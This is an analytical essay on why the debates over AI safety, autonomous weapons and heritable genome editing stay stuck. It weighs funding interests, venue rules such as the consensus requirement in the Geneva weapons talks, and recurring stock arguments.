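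Public First wants stronger safeguards. Its best-known donor, the AI company Anthropic, gave its parent organization, Public First Action, $20 million in February and announced another $20 million in July (Reuters, *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group*, 2026). By December the network's Democratic branch had spent $18.5 million on races (Transformer, *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*) and its Republican branch $7.9 million (Transformer, *Defending Our Values PAC*). Anthropic barred the use of its gift on elections (Sledge, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, 2026), so other donors must have paid for the campaigning. The law does not require Public First Action to name them.

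The networks announce much larger totals. Leading the Future and its affiliates claimed more than $140 million by April (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026), and Public First Action claimed $80 million by the end of June (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Committees in the same network pay one another, so adding up what each has raised counts some dollars twice. Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for limits on such spending, counts over $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors in *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026).

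The money had little visible effect on who won. The two networks spent $21.3 million on one candidate in a Democratic primary for Congress, Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's AI safety law. Leading the Future paid for attacks on Bores, and Public First paid to support him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. In November, most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races also lost, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

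The AI camps are years older than either network, so this spending can't have created them. It may still harden them, because dozens of people now earn their living by defeating the other side. Both networks have a branch for each political party, so they at least have a reason to keep AI from becoming a partisan issue.

The donors also pose a problem for simple versions of the money explanation. Anthropic and OpenAI sell much the same product, yet Anthropic supports one network and OpenAI's president the other. A critic can say that Anthropic wants rules that would burden smaller rivals, and Citation Needed's *Public First* mentions suspicions that Anthropic's policies would benefit its own business. But if Anthropic had opposed regulation, the same critic could have said it was protecting its profits. If a financial interest can explain either position, it doesn't predict which one a company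 will take.

### Each side says the other is bought

Accusations about money multiplied after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning about AI that drew an enormous audience. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, Wang (2026) describes a network of charities, political committees and research groups that planned to win public support for slowing AI development. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and many of its members treat AI risk as the top priority. Wang's article appeared in the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper that the technology investor Peter Thiel co-founded.

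The online commentator Kevin Bass (2026) went further, arguing that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, cannot judge Anthropic independently because METR's funders hold Anthropic shares, which he valued at more than $7 billion. The sums are Bass's own, but his general point has some basis. Stan's report on safety funding also says that the next wave of money depends on stock listings by AI companies, and Anthropic's took place in November. People who warn about these companies may thus receive grants that grow when the companies prosper. How this would affect their opinions is less clear. Bass thinks it rewards alarm, because alarm makes the technology look powerful and brings in regulation. It could just as well reward silence, because strict regulation might lower the value of the shares.

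On the other side, Johnston (2026) blames the AI industry for much of the criticism in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* Tyler Johnston founded the Midas Project, a nonprofit that presses AI companies on safety, so he has a stake as well. He collected more than 10,000 posts from dozens of accounts and found that attacks on safety advocates jumped right after Coxon's resignation. Many came from accounts tied to the White House, Leading the Future or Andreessen's firm, though some came from people with no known link to the industry. Johnston searched for accounts that spread these attacks, so his data cannot show how much of the skepticism about AI risk comes from the industry. He concedes that many well-funded groups promote the opposite message.

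AI ethics researchers have made a similar charge for longer. In a 2022 essay in *Wired*, Gebru argued that effective altruists' money was pushing AI research in a dangerous direction.

Few of the people who track the funding are neutral about it. The Tarbell Center, which Bass accuses of paying for alarming journalism, publishes Transformer, one of the main sources on campaign spending. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* nevertheless criticizes its own side, which is some evidence that a funder's sympathies do not determine everything a newsroom publishes.

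### Separate careers

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) tried to measure segregation directly. The study took papers from twelve computer science conferences between 2020 and 2025 and used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on AI safety or AI ethics. It classed a paper as safety or ethics if the paper matched only that field's keywords. Only 9.5% matched both. It scored authors the same way, based on their papers, and linked any two who had written a paper together. Dropping people with a single paper left 4,564 authors.

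In the study, 83.1% of co-authorship links stayed inside one community. If the same people had chosen co-authors without regard to field, only about half would have. For every link between the communities, there were about 2.8 between two safety authors and 2.1 between two ethics authors.

The figure probably overstates the separation. Each author's label depends on their papers, so people who write together tend to get the same label whatever their other interests. Just over half of the 4,564 authors had used vocabulary from both lists, and the percentages add up only if the count assigned each of them to a single side.

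Roytburg and Miller then removed the authors with the most co-authors to see how much the connections between the communities depended on them. The communities gradually became more separate, with the internal share rising to 85.8% without the top 100 authors and 90.7% without the top 400, nearly a tenth of the network.

In a second test, Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chains of co-authors linking safety authors to ethics authors, and found that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of them. When they removed 100 authors, that share fell to zero, which they take as a sign of extreme fragility. But it also fell to zero in the randomized networks they used for comparison, so we can infer little about AI research in particular from that drop. On a simpler measure, chains of five links or fewer connected 16.9% of pairs of safety and ethics authors, compared with 21.5% when labels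 were assigned at random, a real difference but not a large one.

The study also does not show that money causes the separation. Roytburg and Miller blame separate conferences, departments and funding streams, and suggest shared technical problems as one remedy, but they did not measure anyone's funding or career. Careers could still plausibly have this effect. A doctoral student in AI safety may have a supervisor, a fellowship funder and a future employer who all belong to the same field, and a joint paper with an ethics researcher may impress none of them.

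### Weapons and embryos

There is less evidence on funding in the other two debates. Foundations, charities and some governments have paid for the campaign to ban autonomous weapons. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit whose early donors included Elon Musk, paid for *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 film about tiny drones that hunt people. Military money has supported research on robots that follow ethical rules. The US Army funded Ronald Arkin's early work on the subject, and in 2014 the US Navy gave several universities $7.5 million to study how machines might reason about right and wrong.

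Each side's funding matches its argument, but Arkin has also supported a moratorium on these weapons until they can meet the standards he describes, which one would not expect if he were simply speaking for the army.

In heritable genome editing, the largest commercial interests have favored caution. Most gene-editing companies develop treatments for patients, and a scandal over edited babies could damage the whole industry. Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, who co-founded such companies, joined a 2019 call for a moratorium on heritable editing. These incentives may be changing. In 2025 a startup called Preventive raised about $30 million from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and others to study whether embryo editing can be safe. If such companies multiply, some researchers' careers will for the first time depend on embryo editing being found safe.

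### Did the money or the opinion come first?

A link between money and opinion has at least three possible explanations. The money may have changed the opinion, the opinion may have attracted the money, or something else may have produced both, as when a scientist's early success with a technology leads to optimism about it and to a consulting contract. Knowing who funds whom isn't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

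To test whether funding changes researchers' views or goes to people who already agree with the funder, a study could compare what researchers wrote before and after their first grant from a company or a cause. A better study would compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with applicants who narrowly missed it, since the two groups should have held similar views beforehand. If their views then diverged, the money would be the likely reason. No such study seems to exist for any of the three debates.

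People with little to lose are a useful check on this explanation. Retired researchers no longer need grants, so if they hold their old positions as firmly as younger colleagues on short contracts, money is probably not the reason. Reputation might be, since it can be as hard to give up as a salary. Coxon gave up a job to speak out, so in that case opinion mattered more than money. The case doesn't count entirely against the money explanation, though, because it suggests that some people who stay in their jobs may keep quiet to protect them.

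### Mixing the money and sharing the jobs

If money and careers do keep a debate stuck, independent or mixed funding should loosen it. Guillemaud and colleagues propose that companies, governments and campaign groups all pay into a common pot for crop research, and that an independent agency choose which projects to support. No researcher's next grant would then depend on pleasing a company. A similar pot for AI could combine money from AI companies, Coefficient Giving and the foundations that support AI ethics. The selection panel would need members from both camps, or each camp would suspect that the other controlled it.

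Jobs that span both camps should help reduce the segregation between them. If a university appointed someone jointly to an AI safety group and an AI ethics group, both would have a say in that person's promotion, and work that drew on both fields would become an advantage. For autonomous weapons, a military lawyer could spend two years at a humanitarian organization and then return to the same career.

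These changes would take effect at different speeds. Researchers whose funders influence them could change their conclusions within a grant or two. Where funders have mostly selected people who already agreed with them, opinion would shift only as new people replaced them, which happens slowly. A common pot might therefore be working even if it had produced little visible change after three years.

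## Explanation three: the venue decides which arguments count

People with secure incomes and no group to please can still repeat the same arguments for years if the venue accepts only certain points. At an inquiry into a new runway, for example, the rules might let residents talk about noise and traffic but not about whether people should fly less. A resident who objects to flying itself will then talk about noise. If the airport offers quieter aircraft, she will still object, and its lawyers will conclude that nothing could satisfy her. Nobody will have answered her real objection, because the rules kept her from raising it.

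If rules like these cause much of what looks like stubbornness, replacing the participants would change little, because the newcomers would face the same rules. The best-known study of this concerns genetic engineering, where government commissions narrowed the range of arguments. In the talks on autonomous weapons, the main obstacle is the consensus rule.

### From ends to means

In *Playing God?* (2002), the sociologist John Evans asks why people in the American debate over human genetic engineering stopped arguing about what the technology was for. In what he calls a "thick" argument, people debate ends as well as means by asking whether a technology fits their ultimate values. They might ask, for example, whether parents should choose their children's traits at all. In a "thin" argument, people take the ends as given and ask which means achieve them best, such as whether gene editing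 or embryo testing is the safer way to avoid a disease.

Evans collected writing on the subject from 1958 to 1995 and analyzed who cited whom, which shows whose work writers in each period thought they had to answer. He also studied documents and interviews from two commissions, one set up by the government and one by the United Methodist Church, according to the Louisville Institute's *Playing God?*, a summary of the research behind the book.

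Juho Ritola's 2003 review of the book, also titled *Playing God?*, summarizes Evans's history of the debate. Scientists dominated it in the 1950s, and some hoped to improve the human species. In the mid-1960s theologians began to ask who had chosen that goal. Because legislators were considering limits on genetic research, these questions threatened scientists' control of their field. Scientists responded by claiming a more modest aim, the relief of suffering, and by steering the debate toward government advisory commissions. The commissions judged techniques by a few principles that almost nobody rejects: respect for people's choices (autonomy), doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. A new profession, bioethics, developed to do this work.

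Evans thinks commissions prefer thin arguments because of their audience. In *What is Bioethics?*, he writes that the most important change was the rise of the bureaucratic state as a consumer of bioethics in the 1970s and 1980s. An unelected official can defend a rule by saying that patients consented and that the benefits outweighed the risks, but can't easily defend it by saying that it honors God's creation, because many citizens don't believe that God created the world.

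In 1980 the leaders of three American religious organizations, one Protestant, one Jewish and one Catholic, warned President Carter about the dangers of genetic engineering. The same presidential commission that proposed the statute on brain death took up the matter. In its 1982 report, the commission interpreted the complaint that scientists were "playing God" mainly as a warning about responsibility and unforeseen consequences. A commission can weigh consequences against benefits, but it has no way to weigh the claim that some powers do not belong to human beings.

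Evans thinks particular people with particular interests brought the change about. He therefore rejects the explanations that a wider public needed a shared language and that modern societies always drift toward calculation. His early findings also count against a purely religious explanation. Secular arguments, including the argument that some acts are wrong whatever their results, lost ground along with theology.

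### What Evans's critics say

The bioethicist Paul Root Wolpe (2003), in *Review of John H. Evans, Playing God?*, admires the book but finds its argument circular, because Evans concludes that bioethicists make thin arguments but does not count anyone who makes thick arguments as a bioethicist. This definition excludes Paul Ramsey and Joseph Fletcher, whom most of the field regards as its founders, and Leon Kass, whom President George W. Bush chose to lead his bioethics council.

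Kass's council also counts against the claim about commissions. Its 2003 report *Beyond Therapy* asked whether people should want longer lives, better memories or chosen children, which are questions about ends. So a government commission can argue about ends if the president appoints people who want to. This suggests that a commission's membership matters as well as its audience. However, the report changed few rules, roughly as Evans would expect.

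Wolpe adds that the early commissions sounded much like the Nuremberg Code and the Declaration of Helsinki, two older statements on research with human subjects. If so, the commissions did not invent the thin style. He also doubts that the style is a fault, suggesting that in a liberal democracy people should argue about ultimate ends in newspapers, from pulpits and around watercoolers, and that a public commission may do better to avoid the subject.

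Ritola suggests more simply that the theologians lost because some of their arguments were unclear. If "playing God" means any interference with nature, people do it daily, and if it means only supernatural acts, nobody can do it. Either way, the objection deserves to lose in any venue. Evans holds that whether an argument counts as good depends on its social context, which makes his theory hard to test because a bad argument and an excluded one would look the same. It is fair to conclude that commissions filtered arguments, but nobody has shown how many good ones they excluded.

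The filtering would help explain why debates get stuck even if Wolpe is right that it is proper. Commission members make progress on safety and consent, while people who object to the ends make their case elsewhere, and the commission has no reason to reply. The 2020 Geneva Statement, for example, argued mainly that embryo editing meets no medical need, so fewer editing errors would not answer that objection.

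### The genome editing summits

Scientific academies, including the British Royal Society and the American national academies, organized the international summits on human genome editing in Washington in 2015, Hong Kong in 2018 and London in 2023. They followed the model of a 1975 meeting at Asilomar, California, where biologists set out to agree on safety rules for moving genes between organisms and left most of the ethical questions aside. David Baltimore, who helped organize the Asilomar meeting, chaired the committee behind the 2015 summit.

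The 2015 organizers did not exclude ends altogether. Their closing statement set two conditions for heritable editing. Scientists had to resolve the questions of safety and effectiveness, and there had to be "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. Laboratories knew how to work on the first condition, but nobody was responsible for defining the second or finding out whether it was met.

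The second condition soon weakened. In 2017 a committee of the American national academies listed strict requirements for a first clinical trial but did not require prior consensus in society. Evans was one of the committee's 22 members, according to *The Ethics of Human Gene Editing*, a list of his publications. At the 2018 summit He Jiankui described the experiment that had produced the first gene-edited children. The organizers condemned it but called for a responsible path toward future trials. The academies then asked an international commission to describe that path, not to judge whether anyone should take it.

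In 2023, the London organizers called heritable editing unacceptable "at this time" and gave most of the program to treatments for existing patients. They also said the public debate had to continue. An opponent would notice that "at this time" makes this a question of timing.

Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha, who founded the Global Observatory for Genome Editing, object to this arrangement. They argue that when scientists define the problem, the public gets a say only on questions the scientists have already chosen, usually when the important ones are no longer open to debate. Jasanoff and Hurlbut proposed the observatory in 2018 to gather views from many cultures and disciplines, and it held its own summit in 2025.

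The venue explanation is only partly convincing here. The change in the conditions and the commission's narrow task both fit Evans's account. But the academies cannot license anything, and parliaments in many countries have prohibited heritable editing. Opponents who were marginal at the summits have done well in other venues. The summits may have left the two camps talking past each other without deciding what anyone is allowed to do.

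### How one state can stop 128

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty, restricts weapons that injure people excessively or strike without distinguishing soldiers from civilians. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so each has a veto. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) quotes Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, who writes that consensus has "gradually shifted from an aspiration to a requirement". Members can't settle disputes over procedure by majority vote, as many other international bodies can.

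Under this rule, a government that wants no new law can block one each year by reading out last year's statement. It doesn't have to persuade anyone or answer objections, and conceding a point could only weaken its position. Governments that do want a law need every objector's consent, so they offer softer wording, which can then become the starting point for the next round.

The consensus rule makes failure common, although the members did ban blinding lasers by consensus in 1995. In 2006 Austria's delegate regretted that five years of intensive work had produced no protocol on anti-vehicle mines, according to a United Nations record. Since the 1990s the members have added only one protocol, in 2003, which deals with clearing up unexploded munitions and restricts no weapon.

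The venue also filters arguments in the debate over autonomous weapons, much as it did in Evans's commissions. The question of whether a machine can tell a soldier from a farmer fits easily under a treaty against excessive injury and indiscriminate attack, but the claim that a machine's decision to kill wrongs even a lawful target has no obvious place there. Delegates can still make that claim, but the side that thinks existing law is enough has a veto and would rather discuss the law.

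Since 2024 a group of government experts, chaired by the Netherlands, had worked on a draft. Its mandate was to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025), which left open whether the instrument would be a treaty, a declaration or something in between. In September 2025, 42 countries said the draft was good enough to start negotiating, and a year later more than 70 did, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the research arm of Stop Killer Robots.

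The formal meetings showed little of this movement. The members' annual meeting in November 2025 lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. The experts adopted their final report by consensus on September 4, 2026. Three weeks later, the Washington Post reported that the United States and Russia had removed safeguards from the draft, according to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026).

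### The review conference of November 2026

The members hold a larger review conference every few years. The UN Secretary-General had set 2026 as the deadline for starting treaty negotiations. On October 22 a group of 50 states led by Ireland proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, after which the experts would hand over a draft protocol. The details come from Guardian reporting summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

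The first fight was over observer organizations' speaking rights. In the week before the conference, Russia refused to accept the agendas of two smaller meetings under the same convention unless observers spoke only at the end of the day. Russia was objecting to the European Union's use of its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. It also wanted the observer session to stop if any member objected to what an observer said, which Ireland called "a prospective veto". The United States opposed these conditions too. Both meetings ended without an agenda, and on Monday, November 16, Russia blocked the agenda of the review conference itself.

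When delegates did reach the subject, more than 100 states wanted a new law, according to the Guardian report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). Stop Killer Robots counted 98 that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. Seven of them (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) led the effort and wanted a treaty within a year.

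Jurist reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was deliberately stalling, while the American delegates were looking for wording that everyone could accept.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how the text changed. Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, publishes Løvold's newsletter, and he describes closed meetings partly from what delegates said in the hallways. The outcome he reports matches the other accounts.

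| When | Wording under discussion | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 | A clear majority supports it |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" | Every important term is in dispute |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law | New rules only "where appropriate" |
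| Friday night | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" | No longer necessarily a treaty |
| Saturday, about 2:00 a.m. | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Legal force left for later |
| Saturday, 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate" replaces "negotiate"; the prohibitions and restrictions disappear | Text acceptable to Russia |

The word "negotiate" mattered because it would have committed governments to bargaining over a text they meant to adopt. Governments can "elaborate" a document for years without that commitment. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. If so, no argument made in Geneva that night could have succeeded, because the head of the delegation had no authority to agree.

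Under the final mandate, the experts will draft an instrument by consensus in 2027 and 2028, and governments will then decide whether it should be binding. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Both reactions are reasonable, because the experts may now draft a whole instrument and not just its elements, but any member can still stop them.

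### What happens where the majority decides

In the UN General Assembly in New York, each state has one vote and none has a veto, so a government that could block every text in Geneva could only vote against a resolution there. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons and three, including Russia, voted against. In the autumn of 2026 another resolution had the support of 163, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

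Voting can also defeat late obstruction. At a 2021 UN meeting on small arms, Iran raised objections in the final hour. The other delegations held a vote and adopted the text by 114 to 0, according to *BMS7 Daily Update Day 5* (2021) by IANSA, a network of groups that campaign against gun violence.

However, General Assembly resolutions do not bind governments the way a treaty does, and voting for more discussion does not commit them to giving up a weapon. The gap between the 163 states behind the resolution and the 98 that Stop Killer Robots counted in Geneva suggests that dozens of governments are more willing to discuss the subject than to support a treaty.

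### Would the powerful states block rules anywhere?

Skeptics of the venue explanation say that military interests cause the deadlock in Geneva, so changing the voting rule wouldn't end it. Russia and the United States are developing these weapons and don't want a treaty to restrict them. If they lost their veto, they would refuse to sign, and the majority would get a treaty that binds only the states that had already agreed.

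This is largely right about whether the major powers will accept limits. It is less convincing about whether a treaty will exist, which also matters because a treaty can influence manufacturers, banks and allies of the states that stay out. Support for negotiations rose quickly between 2025 and 2026, but the official mandate changed by only a few words. Under majority rule, that rise in support could have opened negotiations. The dispute over the European Union's speaking time is even clearer evidence. It was unrelated to autonomous weapons, and it could delay a conference about them only because the other states could not outvote Russia on the agenda.

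The veto also hides what other governments think. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian's reports, France and Germany were among the 50 states that called for a negotiating mandate in October, and then among those that resisted being bound in November. A government can ask for negotiations while hoping for a weak result, and it never has to reveal that hope as long as Russia is certain to object first. Some of the 98 states may therefore be less committed than they seem.

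A harder problem for the venue explanation is that participants help choose the venue. In Evans's history, scientists steered the debate toward commissions because they expected better treatment there. States with advanced weapons have a similar reason to keep talks in a body where they have a veto. So the venue may partly result from the interests it seems to explain. But once people settle on a venue, its rules also constrain those who had no part in the choice. When some governments changed their minds about a treaty in 2026, it made almost no difference.

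The rules explain the lack of a treaty better than they explain the disagreement. Philosophers and engineers have argued about autonomous weapons since the 2000s in journals, where no one has a veto, and they still don't agree. The venue explanation fits the AI debate least well, because that debate has no central venue. Its international summits changed emphasis with the host, from extreme risks at Bletchley Park in 2023 to a broader agenda of investment and public benefit in Paris in 2025. Each camp preferred one summit to the other, but there is little sign that either changed its views.

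### What a different venue should change

If venues keep debates stuck, changing the venue or its rules should change the outcome even when the participants stay the same. The smallest reform in Geneva would be to let a majority settle questions of procedure, such as the agenda and the order of speakers, while keeping consensus for new law. Russia could then no longer stop a conference over who speaks when, but it could still block a protocol. Members are unlikely to adopt this reform, because doing so would itself require consensus.

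The larger change would be a separate treaty process, as with landmines. Grete Herlofson, head of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and other countries to prepare one before the review conference began. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch says that states can negotiate a treaty in 15 months. If the venue is the obstacle, a group of willing states can be expected to produce a binding text in about that time, after more than a decade of talks in Geneva. If many of the 98 find reasons to delay once they can no longer blame Russia, the skeptics will have been right that the venue exposed the deadlock but did not cause it.

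For heritable genome editing, the matching reform is a forum that must discuss whether the practice is desirable before it discusses how to make it safe, and whose members are free to answer no. Evans has suggested that bioethicists who advise governments should first use social research to find out what ends the public holds. If the venue explanation is right, supporters in such a forum would have to defend the goal of having genetically related children, and opponents would have to say which uses they reject and why. They might still disagree, but each side would have to answer the other's main argument, which neither the commissions nor the summits required.

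## Explanation four: the same arguments are used again and again

Even in a forum with better rules, people could repeat arguments from earlier debates. In 2004 Philip Bond, a US under-secretary of commerce, said that nanotechnology could reduce hunger and disease, "enabling the blind to see and the deaf to hear", and that trying to halt it would be unethical. Someone could give the same speech about gene editing or AI and change only the name of the technology.

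In 2007 the Dutch scholars Tsjalling Swierstra and Arie Rip quoted Bond when they argued that hardly any ethics is specific to nanotechnology, and that people bring the same stock of arguments to each new technology. If they are right, a debate can get stuck even among open-minded people with nothing to gain, because the replies are as familiar as the arguments.

### The stock of arguments and replies

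The most general arguments are about whether anyone can steer technology. Promoters compare it to a train that nobody can stop, and add that if they hold back, a competitor will go ahead. Swierstra's *Nanotechnology and Technomoral Change* (2013) quotes the motto of the 1933 Chicago World's Fair, "Science Finds – Industry Applies – Man Conforms". Critics often also assume that technology can't be steered, for example when they describe it as a beast that will escape from its cage. Among themselves, promoters are less fatalistic. The chemist Vicki Colvin told the US Congress in 2003 that people tend to react to a new technology with excitement and then with disgust, but that nanotechnology could avoid this by learning from biotechnology's mistakes.

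Arguments from precedent follow a regular order. Promoters call a technology revolutionary to attract money. Critics reply that if it is so new, nobody knows what harm it may do. The promoters then say that it isn't very new after all, since farmers have altered animals by breeding for thousands of years and soot has always contained nano-sized particles. The critics can answer that we should then worry about soot as well. Each reply is a fair answer to the one before, but nobody has had to find out what a given particle does in the lungs.

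People may also argue about how a technology will change moral opinion. Supporters say that the public will get used to it, as it did to trains and in vitro fertilization. Opponents often accept that prediction and treat it as the danger. Their slippery slope argument is that a harmless first use makes the next one acceptable, until people tolerate what they would once have rejected. Even a correct forecast doesn't settle the matter. Religious leaders correctly warned that the contraceptive pill would change sexual morality, but many people now think the change was for the better. The Dutch Embryo Act forbids making embryos for research and also requires a review of the ban after five years, in case moral opinion has changed. Supporters can see that review as open-minded, while opponents can see it as a step down the slippery slope.

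Most debates begin with consequences because promoters begin by promising benefits. Critics can call a promise implausible, as with the prediction that an implanted chip would teach people French. They can also say that the drawbacks outweigh the benefit, or that the promised benefit isn't a benefit at all. Many deaf people objected to cochlear implants, which provide a sense of sound, because they belonged to a community with its own language and didn't think they needed a cure. Critics also say that a technical fix leaves the underlying social problem in place, and supporters reply that the social solution never arrives. The burden of proof tends to fall on the critics, because a developer can usually name the people who will benefit, while the possible victims are distant and anonymous.

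People often appeal to rights and duties when they object to a technology's promises, but supporters do too, citing a duty to relieve suffering or people's freedom to choose. People can resist a principle without rejecting it in several standard ways. They can put another principle first, such as privacy before security. They can say it doesn't apply, for example because an embryo less than two weeks old is not yet a human being. Or they can draw the opposite conclusion from it, as when they argue that the freedom to enhance children leaves parents less free, because if some parents do it, others will have to follow to keep up.

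The usual worry about justice is that the rich will benefit first and pull further ahead. Supporters reply that the benefits eventually spread, and critics answer that the poor can gain and still fall further behind.

Arguments about the good life, such as the objection to "playing God", concern what sort of people we want to be and draw on old stories like Icarus or Frankenstein's monster. Swierstra and Rip noticed that supporters of a new technology often don't rebut these arguments, but treat them as private beliefs and go back to risks and benefits, which are easier to manage. Evans found much the same in bioethics commissions. Since nobody has answered the objections, people raise them again about the next technology.

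People also expect their opponents to take familiar positions. In 2003 Greenpeace UK published a report on nanotechnology that discussed opportunities as well as risks, and that admitted its proposed moratorium on releasing manufactured nanoparticles would be impractical. Two prominent promoters of new technology accused Greenpeace of propaganda and "industrial terrorism". Swierstra and Rip think the two men were reacting more to Greenpeace's reputation than to its report.

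### One chain through three debates

One sequence of these arguments appears in all three debates. Someone says the technology is coming anyway, because others will build it if we don't. They conclude that a ban would fail and that the sensible course is to regulate. Opponents reply that the regulation will loosen over time.

In the debate over autonomous weapons, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) describes "if we don't develop them, others will" as a refrain of several great powers. The law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman took this a step further in a paper subtitled "Why a Ban Won't Work and How the Laws of War Can". The legal scholar Michael Schmitt argued that the weapons would have lawful uses because "not every battlespace contains civilians". Human Rights Watch's *Advancing the Debate on Killer Robots* (2014) quotes Schmitt and replies that defenders of cluster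 munitions, which scatter many small bombs over an area, used to make a similar argument. They said an army could lawfully drop them on a lone target in an empty desert. The expanded 2016 edition points out that armies went on to use them in populated parts of Iraq and Lebanon.

Supporters of heritable genome editing have reasoned similarly. *Addressing challenges in the clinical applications associated with CRISPR/Cas9 technology*, from 2017, calls a complete ban "unfeasible" because CRISPR is so easy to obtain. According to *Germline genome editing versus preimplantation genetic diagnosis*, many experts were asking after He Jiankui's experiment when clinical trials would begin, not whether they should. In 2019 the scientists George Daley, Robin Lovell-Badge and Julie Steffann published "After the storm—A responsible path for genome editing". Edward Lanphier, who ran a company developing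 gene-editing treatments, and four colleagues had already made the slippery-slope argument in 2015, warning that even clearly medical changes to embryos could lead to enhancement.

In AI the argument is usually about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) quotes Sam Altman as "confident we know how to build AGI" and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as expecting human-level AI in "probably three to five years". It also quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essay circulated widely in Washington: "In the race to AGI, the free world's very survival will be at stake." *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a Senate hearing in May 2025, where Republican Ted Cruz said that "America has to beat China in the AI race", Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to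 win against China", and Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". It argues that the fear of falling behind has itself become an argument against regulating AI.

Some speakers add that their rivals would put the technology to worse use. In hearings analyzed in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), Senator Chris Coons said that China wanted AI to reinforce the values of its Communist Party, and that he wanted AI that strengthens "open markets, open societies, and democracy". Swierstra and Rip described this version of the argument in 2007: somebody will do it, so we, with our higher standards, had better take part.

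Whether others will go ahead is a factual question, and the answer differs among the three technologies. The claim is most plausible for weapons, since several rival armies are developing them. In embryo editing, one scientist, He Jiankui, did go first, but a Chinese court sent him to prison in 2019 and the predicted rush did not follow in the next few years.

For AI, the evidence of a race with China is mixed. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reports that officials close to President Biden privately told reporters they judged every move by whether it kept China from winning. But it describes the race with China as largely a Western fiction and says the real race is among companies based mainly in the United States. China invests heavily in AI too, though that is not the same as trying to reach AGI first. As recently as October 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple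 Risk of an AI Race* (2026) found little sign that China was trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, but warned that China may feel compelled to if enough people say there is a race. Repeating the claim could therefore make it true, which is a good reason to check it each time.

### Who answers for a killing by a machine?

The best-known exchange about autonomous weapons has lasted almost twenty years. In 2007, Robert Sparrow argued that a just war requires somebody to be answerable for the deaths, but that no programmer, commander or machine can fairly take the blame when an autonomous weapon kills. A machine that learns will do things its programmers could not predict, and the more it decides for itself, the less fair it is to blame the commander. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act on their own but are not responsible enough to take the blame, and concludes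 that armies should not use the weapons, however accurate they are.

Ronald Arkin argues that a robot only has to behave better than human soldiers, not perfectly. In a US Army survey in Iraq in 2006, about one in ten soldiers and Marines admitted to mistreating civilians, by hitting them or damaging their property without need. Arkin's design includes an "ethical governor", software that checks each planned attack against the laws of war and blocks the unlawful ones. In a direct answer to Sparrow, the design also has a human operator explicitly accept responsibility before a mission begins.

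Human Rights Watch doubts that anyone will ever build a working ethical governor. It adds that even a working one would not solve the problem, because a machine following an algorithm cannot be at fault. Robots would lack fear and anger, as Arkin says, but they would also lack compassion, so a dictator could order them to fire on a crowd that soldiers might refuse to shoot.

Anderson and Waxman reply that it would be wrong to "sacrifice real-world gains consisting of reduced battlefield harm" to a principle that a human must always be accountable. Human Rights Watch maintains that "no technological improvements can solve the fundamental problem" of leaving the decision to a machine. One side is concerned with the number of civilian deaths and the other with who is accountable for them, so better technology strengthens Arkin's case but barely affects Sparrow's. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026),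 a survey in nine countries, separates the two kinds of opposition by measuring opposition on principle with three statements, including that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, and leaving out objections that depend on how well the weapons perform.

Since 2007, the debate has gained legal detail, among other things. A commander is liable for failing to prevent or punish a subordinate's crime, but a robot has no criminal intent, so there may be no crime to prevent. Victims who sue face the legal immunity of governments and, in the United States, of many military contractors. A fund could compensate them without proof of fault, but it would not establish who was to blame.

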